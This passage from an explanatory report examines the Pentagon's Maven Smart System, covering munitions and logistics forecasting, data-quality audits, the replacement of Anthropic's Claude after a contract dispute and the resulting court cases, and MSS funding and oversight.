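The Pentagon has its own project for users with low connectivity, called the Virtual Joint Operations Center. Officials requested $60 million for it in fiscal 2027, at most 4 percent of the sum they requested to expand access to MSS, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. They described it as a "browser-based virtual command center" meant to supplement MSS and other cloud-based software. Units should not need to install special software to use it in a browser, and a simple page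 could leave out data-heavy imagery.

But a browser still has to load its page from a server. If that server is in a distant cloud, the tool will help a platoon with a slow link but not one with no link. If the military runs the server on equipment in the field, the tool could help both. The budget documents don't specify where the server will run, and a Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop more in the spring. No results from field use appear to be public.

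## Supplies, munitions, readiness and budgets

Situation reports list what units have today, but planning a long war also requires knowing what they will have in three months. The war with Iran showed that planners lacked this information about munitions, Defense One reported. In late September 2026, Stanley said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last. He asked whether its supply chains could sustain fighting like the strikes on Iran "over months, years," according to Harper.

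Stanley wants the data to cover goods that manufacturers have not yet delivered, so that the Pentagon can prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. He said this more than 200 days after the war with Iran began.

### Checking a strike plan against the stockpile

A command can have enough missiles for a whole campaign and still run out in the middle of it. In an invented example, a command starts with 600 cruise missiles and plans to fire 30 a day for the first 10 days and 10 a day for the next 80. It expects 300 more on the evening of day 30 and another 300 on the evening of day 80. The plan needs 1,100 missiles and the command will have 1,200 in all, but it will run out at the end of day 70 and have none to fire for the next 10 days.

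For each day of the plan, the planner has to check how many missiles are left, which is the starting stock plus deliveries so far, minus missiles fired so far.

| Point in the invented plan | Fired so far | Delivered so far | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of day 10 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| End of day 30, after the delivery | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| End of day 70 | 900 | 300 | 0 |
| End of day 80, before the delivery | 1,000 | 300 | −100 |

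The command would have no missiles for ten days. If the planner sees this at the start, the command has time to bring the second delivery forward, use another weapon for some targets, or fire 8 missiles a day instead of 10 from day 11, which would make the stock last until day 80.

A spreadsheet can do this arithmetic, but getting correct inputs is harder because the strike plan is in MSS, the stock figures are in the services' ammunition records, and the delivery dates come from manufacturers and transport planners. If 60 of the original 600 missiles were awaiting repair but recorded as usable, the command would run out on day 64 instead of day 70. If the first delivery came 15 days late, the command would run out on day 40. Another command might also be counting on the same deliveries, and neither could tell from its own plan.

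### What runs in MSS now

Officials have described several uses of MSS for supplies and readiness, at very different stages.

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Transportation Command's picture of the areas where it operates | In use since 2025 |
| Northern Command's sharing of logistics data | Announced in 2024; the command has since linked MSS to an Army data platform |
| Marine Corps reports on personnel, equipment and supplies (ODIN) | In use, mandatory since July 2026 |
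| The 18th Airborne Corps's ammunition tracker | In trial, May and August 2025 |
| Munitions needed for each target, shown in the targeting tool | Announced |
| A 90-day munitions picture, supply chains and budgets | Announced |

Transportation Command moves troops and equipment for the other commands. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) describes its use of MSS as a way to improve awareness of what is happening where the command operates. The command's intelligence director, Navy Captain Tim Raymie, credited its commander and its operations directorate with pushing for the software. MSS linked intelligence and operations from the beginning. Seeing a threat near a port helps a transport planner, but it is a different job from tracking cargo.

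Northern Command has stated a clearer interest in supplies. Its commander, General Gregory Guillot, said in August 2024 that it would use MSS to share targeting information and live logistics data with other commands, Aviation Week reported. He expected to complete the move to MSS that fall. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, writes that the Army and Northern Command have since integrated MSS with Army Vantage, the Army's own Palantir-built platform for data on its people, equipment and readiness. Both systems keep running, and it is unclear how much of the data passing between them concerns supplies.

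ODIN comes closest to being a readiness tool in everyday use. It adds up what Marine units have now, but the Corps has not said that it forecasts what they will have later. There appears to be no public record of a budget tool running in MSS.

The ammunition tracker is the best-documented attempt to link supply data to operations. In *From Reactive to Proactive*, Payne and Tan (2026), both officers at the 18th Airborne Corps, describe how the corps's logistics planners built it for the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Before that, logisticians repeatedly contacted units and added up their ammunition by hand, finishing just in time for the meetings where staff chose targets. The planners realized that AFATDS, the Army's artillery control software, already logs the rounds fired in each mission. They used Foundry to build a chart of stocks, expected firing and planned resupply, and Palantir's engineers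 helped connect it to AFATDS.

In May 2025 the connection kept failing because the AFATDS terminal's network address changed, and engineers had to reconfigure it repeatedly. In August the connection held for the whole five-day exercise. Two rival products, Govini's Ark and Rune Technologies' TyrOS, received the same data, and TyrOS also used it to generate options for resupply. The trial is therefore good evidence that artillery data can help logisticians, but it does little to show that they need MSS for this.

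Payne and Tan acknowledge that the tracker also has faults. A soldier at the gun still enters the type and number of rounds by hand, so the corps needs traditional status reports to verify what is left. The forecast assumes that units fire their full allowance every day and that every resupply mission succeeds. If a battery with an allowance of 100 rounds a day fired only 40 a day, a five-day forecast would overstate its use by 300 rounds. The tracker replaced phone calls and manual sums, but it still gets its data from AFATDS, a computer system more than 30 years old.

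The corps's planners next want to add weaponeering tables to Target Workbench, the targeting tool in MSS. Staff use these tables to work out what it takes to hit a target successfully, so they would see the munitions a target requires while they are choosing it. The strike plan would then produce the forecast, which is the link Stanley said was missing. But the corps tested its tracker on artillery ammunition over a few days, whereas Stanley needs a forecast that covers many weapons, several commands and at least three months.

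### Palantir's other work on supplies

Palantir also sells the Pentagon supply software that is separate from MSS. In September 2026 the Army awarded a Palantir subsidiary $48.1 million for software to manage ammunition from planning and production to final disposal. Palantir has 12 months to develop it. Terrill (2026), in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*, reports that the software will consolidate nine older platforms. These are separate from the "eight or nine systems" in Stanley's March remarks, which were about targeting. Terrill lists MSS and Army Vantage as other Palantir programs.

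The award addresses part of the munitions problem. According to an Army journal article that Terrill cites, the old ammunition systems operate independently, so a change in a unit's training schedule may not reach the forecast of its ammunition needs. The Army wants the new software to produce better forecasts and work for units with poor connections. The software could later supply MSS with stock figures, though the Army has not announced such a link.

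The Army is also modernizing its ammunition records in other ways. *Enterprise Business Systems* (Christ, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Army gave pilot users a tool for planning the supply and distribution of conventional ammunition, as part of a program to merge its business systems. *US Army fields new system for sweeping munitions planning, management* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the first part of another system, TACTMIS, would replace the older TAMIS, which was due to retire on 30 October. The Army has used TAMIS to calculate and approve units' ammunition allowances, according to the U.S. Army's *Munitions Sustainment*. Unlike Stanley's "six, eight, ten" systems, TAMIS is named and has a retirement date, but its replacement is not MSS. TACTMIS probably isn't Palantir's new ammunition software either, since the company had only just started its 12 months of work.

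Boeing, L3Harris and other manufacturers use another Palantir product, Warp Speed, which connects them with suppliers and shows production data, Jamison writes. A planner might learn from that data that missiles due on day 30 will arrive on day 45. A link between Warp Speed and MSS would therefore be valuable for a 90-day forecast, but there is no public evidence of one.

Warp Speed is also the most likely subject of a memo that some readers took for news about MSS. In the memo, dated 4 August 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through March 2027 and to look for ways to pay for more until the end of 2028. The $243.9 million limit covers eight months and is about five times the value of the ammunition award. Federal News Network obtained the memo and reported on it under the headline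 "Pentagon wants to spend millions on Palantir with few details".

Feinberg credited Palantir with helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions and the vehicles that deliver them. He named no product, but this sounds more like Warp Speed than MSS. Jamison describes MSS as designed to identify bottlenecks in supply chains and logistics, which doesn't fit its origins in targeting. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official declined to clarify what the money would buy. The memo is therefore not evidence that MSS has moved into supplies.

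Accounts also differ on the memo's status. Jamison calls it a draft, while DefenseScoop, whose reporter viewed it, writes that Feinberg issued it. Either way, it is an instruction to find money, not a contract. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) points out that Feinberg gave none of the accepted reasons for skipping a competition, such as urgency or having only one responsible supplier. A contracting officer would have to justify that choice in writing, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*.

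Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The Register that the memo might only be a request for ideas. The Pentagon official called the memo standard practice and told DefenseScoop that other companies had been the subject of similar memos, but would not give examples. By contrast, Palantir won the $48.1 million ammunition award in a six-week competition.

### The War Data Platform and GenAI.mil

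Much of the data for a 90-day forecast would have to come from outside MSS. The Pentagon's main program for collecting such data is the War Data Platform, which CDAO also runs. It draws on more than 700 sources and supplies standardized data to other applications, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). Stanley said in June that the platform had added dozens of feeds during the war with Iran as the combatant command asked for them. MSS presumably received them.

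The War Data Platform is meant to gather and standardize data, while MSS displays it and lets staff act on it. The two overlap because users can also bring in and transform data with Foundry inside MSS, as the 18th Airborne Corps did with its ammunition tracker. The Pentagon is not merging them. CDAO lists Elizabeth Chirico as the platform's own program director, and in June Accenture Federal Services won a contract worth up to $821 million over five years to integrate the platform.

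Until January 2026, the War Data Platform was part of Advana, an earlier attempt to put everything in one place. The Pentagon comptroller's office created Advana because staff struggled to get data out of business systems that mostly could not work together. Offices then built so many tools on Advana that it became a "victim of its own success", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). CDAO's Andrew Mapes said many of those tools may not have served the Pentagon as a whole.

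Feinberg split Advana into three programs in a January memo, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). One runs the War Data Platform, another handles financial management, and the third sorts out the remaining applications. He also ordered a review to move or drop applications that did not help with the audit or other critical work. MSS could also accumulate applications like these, since the Army is teaching soldiers to build their own dashboards in it and the Marine Corps has made it easy to build on shared platforms.

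Critics doubt that the new arrangement will do better. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS asked DefenseScoop why the Pentagon still lacked integrated data for operations and planning after contracts that "add up to billions". The Pentagon replied that Accenture's first task order was designed to deliver measurable results within six months. The award dates from 25 June, so those results should be due around the end of December.

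GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, is also a separate system. It offers Google's Gemini and, more recently, tools from OpenAI and xAI. An officer could ask one of these models to help write a report on ammunition, but the stock figures might come from the War Data Platform, and the units waiting for the ammunition would appear on the map in MSS. A true "everything app" would let the officer do all of this in one place.

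### Why business records are harder to join

Business data should be easier to handle than drone video in some ways, since most of it is already text and numbers in tables. But a wrong stock figure can stay in a database until somebody counts the missiles, whereas a sensor usually measures again. If a radar gives a wrong position for a truck, the next sweep may correct it, and a drone can check. Records also differ in what they count. If one depot enters single missiles and another enters crates of four, "50" could mean 50 missiles or 200.

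Accounting rules add to the problem because accountants and war planners need different information about the same equipment. A missile awaiting repair may still have a value in the accounts even though it cannot be fired. A missile on order affects the budget long before a commander can use it. Planners also need current figures, whereas the accounts have to be accurate as of a fixed reporting date.

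The Pentagon's priority for financial data is passing an audit. In the January memo, Feinberg set a goal of a clean audit opinion for fiscal 2027 on the Defense Working Capital Fund, through which the Pentagon's supply and repair organizations charge their military customers. The goal for the whole Pentagon is a clean opinion for fiscal 2028. He gave the comptroller independent control over the financial side of Advana, much as a military service has over its own data. This probably makes it harder to bring budgets into MSS quickly, because another office with other deadlines controls the records. The audit could still help planners eventually, since auditors want proof that the items on the books exist.

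Advana collected data from 437 systems belonging to at least 55 organizations, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). The auditors examined how CDAO managed connections to the 387 nonfinancial systems and found that it had connected 78 of them, or 20 percent, without an agreement defining each party's responsibilities. The 78 do not include the Global Decision Support System, which the Air Force uses to manage transport flights. CDAO connected that system without an agreement in November 2021 and made one in October 2024, during the audit.

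A forecast may need data from many such systems. If it drew on ten of the 387 at random, the chance that all ten had agreements would be about 0.8¹⁰, or roughly one in ten. A missing agreement may leave nobody clearly responsible for correcting errors in the data, though it doesn't mean the data is wrong.

CDAO also had no general checks that the non-financial data arriving in Advana was complete and accurate, although it had them for financial data. A simple check can reject a negative number of missiles, for example. When a transfer failed, CDAO did not automatically notify the owner of the source system. CDAO staff told the auditors they had not thought the federal standard required these controls for a system as large and complicated as Advana. They also blamed high turnover and staff shortages for some of the weaknesses.

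The Inspector General tested the controls on the connections but not whether the data was correct, so the audit does not show how many records were wrong. For the three systems that the auditors examined closely, users had written their own checks. Staff for senior leaders could name only a few examples of those leaders routinely using non-financial data from Advana, but the auditors noted that decisions about munitions and the time to refill stocks affect the whole Pentagon. Stanley wants to inform those decisions with a 90-day picture, which would show the same kind of data to many more people.

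The Pentagon fully accepted only two of the twelve recommendations. The deputy undersecretary for research and engineering rejected the call for agreements with all 78 systems. CDAO instead planned to reduce, over two years, the number of systems that needed an agreement. The Inspector General also recommended that, where CDAO left out controls, a banner warn users that the data might be inaccurate or incomplete. Planners would need the same warning for stock figures in MSS, because a figure may have passed through several systems before reaching the map.

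## Changing the language model after the dispute with Anthropic

Instead of looking for a figure on the map or in a table, MSS users can type a question, and a large language model, an AI system trained on text, writes the answer. Until 2026 that model was Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems and replaced it with other companies' models.

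### What the language model does

Palantir connects language models to MSS through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes three tools that use AIP. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, so an officer could ask it to summarize a stack of reports before a meeting. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organization's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build small functions that use a language model, such as one that picks out every place name in incoming messages.

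A language model's training data doesn't include where anyone's forces are today. If an officer asks which units within 50 kilometers have enough fuel to move tonight, software has to look up the units and their fuel, pass those records to the model with the question, and show the officer the reply. The answer can be wrong because a record is out of date, as one was at Minab, or because the model misstates a correct one.

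Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that language models can also absorb thousands of computer vision detections and identify patterns over time. For example, a month of detections might show that fuel trucks come to the same wood every third night. Batir said the models also help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. Such interpretations are harder to verify than detections, which analysts can check against a picture.

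MSS also helps US staff share intelligence with allies. Before they show an ally a report, staff have to check the rules on foreign disclosure, a process CSIS calls notoriously slow. MSS has a portal that tracks these rules, processes requests and sends out whatever staff may release. The portal includes a policy library that runs on a language model. A mistake in this process could expose a secret or keep a warning from an ally.

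Palantir's documents and demonstrations show what these tools are for, but they are weak evidence of how well the tools work. Scientific American notes that Claude summarized information for the Pentagon but couldn't fire a weapon. A summary can still influence a person's decision to fire. According to Washington Post reporting relayed by McNamee, MSS had Claude embedded in it and was helping to find and prioritize targets early in the war with Iran. That account doesn't separate Claude's contribution from the rest of the platform's.

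### The claim of a fivefold gain

The unnamed NGA official in Manson's book credited language models with a fivefold gain on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. In the excerpt from the book, the gain is in the number of targets the US could hit in a day. CSIS instead describes a gain in targeting speed, and GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026) refers to the number of targets the military could process. None of these accounts cites a test.

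A gain that large would require language models to take over most of the remaining work. Suppose staff spend an hour on each target, 40 minutes of it reading and writing. A model that did the reading and writing instantly would leave 20 minutes, so staff could handle three times as many targets. To handle five times as many, they would have to cut the hour to 12 minutes, which is possible only if reading and writing take up at least 48 minutes of it. Cukor's estimate that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data would allow a fivefold gain, but he was describing the years before MSS.

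The Pentagon could check the fivefold claim against its own records. When it removed Claude, some users may have worked for a time without any language model. If the claim is right, the number of targets they processed per hour should have dropped sharply.

### How the dispute began

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That November, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude to classified networks through AIP. The Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic in a July 2025 contract, and GZERO Media dates Claude's integration into MSS to the same month.

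Fortune (2026) reported that, until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when he told them how much they depended on one supplier.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's decision. The Pentagon had accepted both prohibitions. In January 2026, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused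 on 26 February.

The next day, Hegseth publicly directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began on 28 February, one day after Hegseth's directive, and US forces fought its opening weeks with Claude still in MSS. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September.

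### What each side argued

The Pentagon's main argument was practical. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official said there was considerable gray area around Anthropic's two limits. For example, people could disagree over whether a drone is fully autonomous if a person picks the target area and the drone picks the target. The official considered it unworkable to negotiate each use with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block one.

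Michael raised a more serious worry in the memo behind the designation, writing of "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would cause its software to stop working. He based these doubts on the company's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and on an Anthropic executive having questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

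Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. It also accused the Pentagon of contradicting itself by banning other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

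That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a military can distrust a supplier and still need months to replace it. But the long phase-out is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that the matter was too urgent to give Anthropic advance notice.

The Pentagon has good reason to want tools that work when a commander needs them. That reason supports choosing another supplier more easily than it supports using a label that Congress created for threats such as sabotage. Public accounts of MSS also don't show it crossing either of Anthropic's limits, since a person orders each strike and the known targets were abroad. The dispute was mostly about future uses and who would decide on them. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quotes a source who thought the "all lawful use" term hardly mattered for unclassified work such as making slides.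 In classified work, it raised hard ethical questions for Anthropic's competitors too.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a risk, and Anthropic challenged both designations in March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of them on 26 March, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief in the other case. Lin struck that designation down on 27 August. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling still leaves the Pentagon free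 to drop Claude and choose another model.

The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review it. On 8 April the judges declined to suspend it while considering the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

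On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, read the law as covering the risk that a supplier might "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its use, whatever the supplier's motive. In their view, Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not remove this risk, because the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version. The Pentagon could protect itself by keeping an old version, but the majority said the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

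Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her reading seems better suited to a law about sabotage. The majority's test would cover almost any AI supplier, because they all change their models' behavior when they train new versions. But the majority had a point that a refusal in the middle of an operation could do harm even if the supplier had been honest about it.

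On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expected it to agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

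A win for Anthropic would not put Claude back into MSS, because the Pentagon could still choose other models. It would matter more to the companies whose models the Pentagon now uses, because it would determine what can happen to them if they refuse a demand.

### The move to other models

In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the work on MSS and other Palantir software had moved "months ago". If "months" means at least two, the change in MSS was complete within about four months of the March order. Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work overall had moved, and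 he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. He did not specify whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

The administration was not entirely united behind the ban. In early September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm it after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it no longer used Claude, according to a BBC report carried by Genbeta in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). This was 33 days after the 180-day limit. The delay arose because Claude was built into so many systems, according to 정's article for the South Korean news site iNews24, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

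Claude's removal is much better documented than the removal of any of Stanley's "six, eight, ten" systems. The product and the date of the order are known, and the Pentagon has announced that the removal is complete. But Claude was part of MSS, not one of the older systems MSS was meant to replace.

At least two other models appear to have replaced Anthropic's in MSS. Michael mentioned Maven users who had tried both newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Google also has an agreement to supply models on classified networks, but his remarks do not establish whether its Gemini model runs in MSS. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the August launch of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, but that portal is separate from MSS, so the launch does not show which models MSS uses.

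Michael said that users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster" than both, though speed is useful only if the answers are right. He offered no measurements, and he was hardly neutral, since he had written the memo behind the designation and a ruling on it was still pending. The comparison was probably also unfair to Claude. The Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude after the March order, so users may have compared a Claude model from the winter with competitors' models from the summer.

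Users can also confuse a model's performance with that of the software around it. At the same conference, an unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed GenAI.mil's lack of agents and an email connection, which would hold back any model.

The comparison would be fairer if Claude and its replacements received the same questions and documents from MSS, and analysts graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the Pentagon saved Claude's answers, it could still do this without running Claude again.

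### Why the switch was possible, and what it cost

Palantir had designed AIP so that customers could change models. Its commercial customers can choose from a catalog, and the company describes its software as model-agnostic. In such a design, the model receives and returns text, while the map, records and user permissions stay in the surrounding software, so engineers can connect another model without rebuilding the whole platform. This may be why MSS was finished before some other classified systems, though Michael did not give a reason.

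The change also required other suppliers. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, reached agreements with the Pentagon in 2026 to provide their technology on classified networks. In remarks quoted by CSIS, Michael said he could not easily "turn on a few other models", because connecting them to protected systems takes a lot of work. AIP's catalog would have been of little use to MSS without that work.

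Most of MSS can probably also run without any language model. Staff can still read a map or move a target across the board when the assistant is unavailable. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith, who leads the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis, said on 20 March that the Corps would not be using Claude in MSS. This was two weeks after the removal order. The Corps nevertheless made MSS compulsory for situation reports in July.

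According to Scientific American, switching models requires engineers to remove each connection to the old model separately, and the new model must pass security reviews before the Pentagon can use it on a classified system. An expert quoted in the article called software changes in the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

People also have to learn how the new model fails. Suppose Claude tended to leave details out of long reports, while its replacement tended to invent them. An analyst used to Claude would look for omissions and might miss the invented details. Functions built in Maven Logic also need new tests, because the new model may format its output differently. If the old model returned only a set of coordinates and the new one adds a polite sentence, the program that receives the coordinates may fail.

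Neither side has published a full account of its costs. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Vincent's report of Michael's remarks gives no figure for the Pentagon's spending on the change or for the hours users spent adapting to it.

Michael said relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon now wants several models. But if staff use ChatGPT for summaries and Grok for quick questions, each job still depends on one supplier unless somebody has tested another model for it. The Pentagon would need to keep a second model ready for each important function and occasionally switch to it in exercises.

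Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon less against a dispute over terms than against one model falling behind. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and Axios reported that executives at both companies shared some of Anthropic's concerns. Google's employees had already helped push the company out of Project Maven in 2018. If the Pentagon demanded something that staff at several companies opposed, it could lose more than one model at once.

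Changing models did not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. The new models still reach MSS through AIP.

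## Money, ownership and oversight

In a memo dated 9 March 2026, three days after the Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed officials to make MSS, the platform that included Claude, a program of record by the end of September. That status gives a program its own line in the budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project On Government Oversight called it "as permanent a position as a program can get" at the Pentagon, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*.

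### What Feinberg ordered

Feinberg's four-page memo contains almost two dozen instructions. He told the Pentagon's research and intelligence directorates to move the administration and oversight of MSS from NGA to CDAO. CSIS reports that he allowed 30 days for moving oversight. The research directorate would also replace NGA as the authorizing official, which decides whether MSS and its cloud systems are secure enough to run on military networks. All MSS contracts would move to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, a large contract through which many offices can buy the company's software.

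Feinberg expected program-of-record status to bring stable funding, rigorous testing and clearer accountability. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher who studied the Army's exercises with MSS, told DefenseScoop that the status was mainly a signal to the services to organize training and maintenance. But she thought MSS had succeeded "because it has very little structure" and would not have grown so fast if it had become a program of record earlier.

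In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May, Stanley (2026) raised a similar worry about such programs, writing that they are built for scale but not for speed. He blamed older ones for delivering software that was obsolete on arrival. He also described turning MSS into such a program. His remedy for newer efforts is a set of seven "pacesetting projects" modeled on the early Project Maven, but MSS is not among them.

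Project Maven had already become a program of record at NGA in 2023, according to a 2024 Palantir press release that DefenseScoop quotes. When DefenseScoop asked how the new transition differed from that one, NGA referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer.

### Whether the Pentagon met the deadline

There appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon finished the transition by the end of September. Eight days before the deadline, Harper described the transition only as something Feinberg had ordered. In late November, Vincent still wrote of a directive to "mature" MSS into a program of record and did not report that it had become one. A Pentagon official had told DefenseScoop in August that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control, which suggests the program was not yet settled.

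The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 already treats MSS as part of a program of record, with planned funding through 2031, and CDAO had an MSS program director by August. It is unclear whether NGA has handed over all its duties or whether every contract has moved to the Army's agreement. Feinberg allowed the research directorate to change the timelines if a task would disrupt delivery of MSS to the troops, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon could therefore miss the September date without violating the memo.

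The Pentagon also hasn't decided who will run MSS permanently. Feinberg asked for a plan to speed up CJADC2, the effort to link all the services' sensors and weapons. The plan was to consider a single manager for that effort and an office that might take over MSS. Pentagon leaders later suggested an office that would combine MSS with CDAO's Edge Data Mesh, which shares data among units in the field. When DefenseScoop asked in August how far the integration had progressed, the Pentagon did not answer directly. If such an office opens, MSS could move again soon after leaving NGA.

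### The contract and the budget line

In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. The government places orders under the contract as it needs them, up to that ceiling. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing expected demand.

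Accounts differ on what that ceiling covers. DefenseScoop treats it as covering MSS from the start, while CSIS describes it as a ceiling for Maven generally and says MSS work came under the contract only in fall 2025. Either way, the ceiling does not show how much Palantir has received.

The budget gives a better idea of planned spending. DefenseScoop found that the fiscal 2027 request funds MSS through a line called Mission Command Applications.

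| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications |
|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million planned |
| 2026 | More than $240 million planned |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion requested |
| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion a year planned |

The request for 2027 is about eight times the figure for 2026. The plan totals at least $9.6 billion from 2027 to 2031. Palantir would not receive all of this, because the budget line also pays for cloud computing, engineers who connect new data sources, and other companies that build applications on MSS.

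More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request is for expanding access to MSS. That exceeds the entire contract ceiling through 2029, which may be one reason for moving the contracts. The Army said in 2025 that it planned to buy up to $10 billion of software from Palantir, according to the Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. Spending $1.5 billion a year on MSS through that agreement would use three-quarters of the $10 billion in five years, leaving a quarter for everything else the Army buys from the company.

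User growth could explain much of the increase. If the $240 million for 2026 served the 100,000 people who were using MSS that September, that was about $2,400 per user. At the same rate, $2 billion would pay for more than 800,000 users. Officials may well be planning for growth on that scale, since Stanley told Congress he wants to reach over three million. But if the number of users only doubled, the cost would rise to about $10,000 per user.

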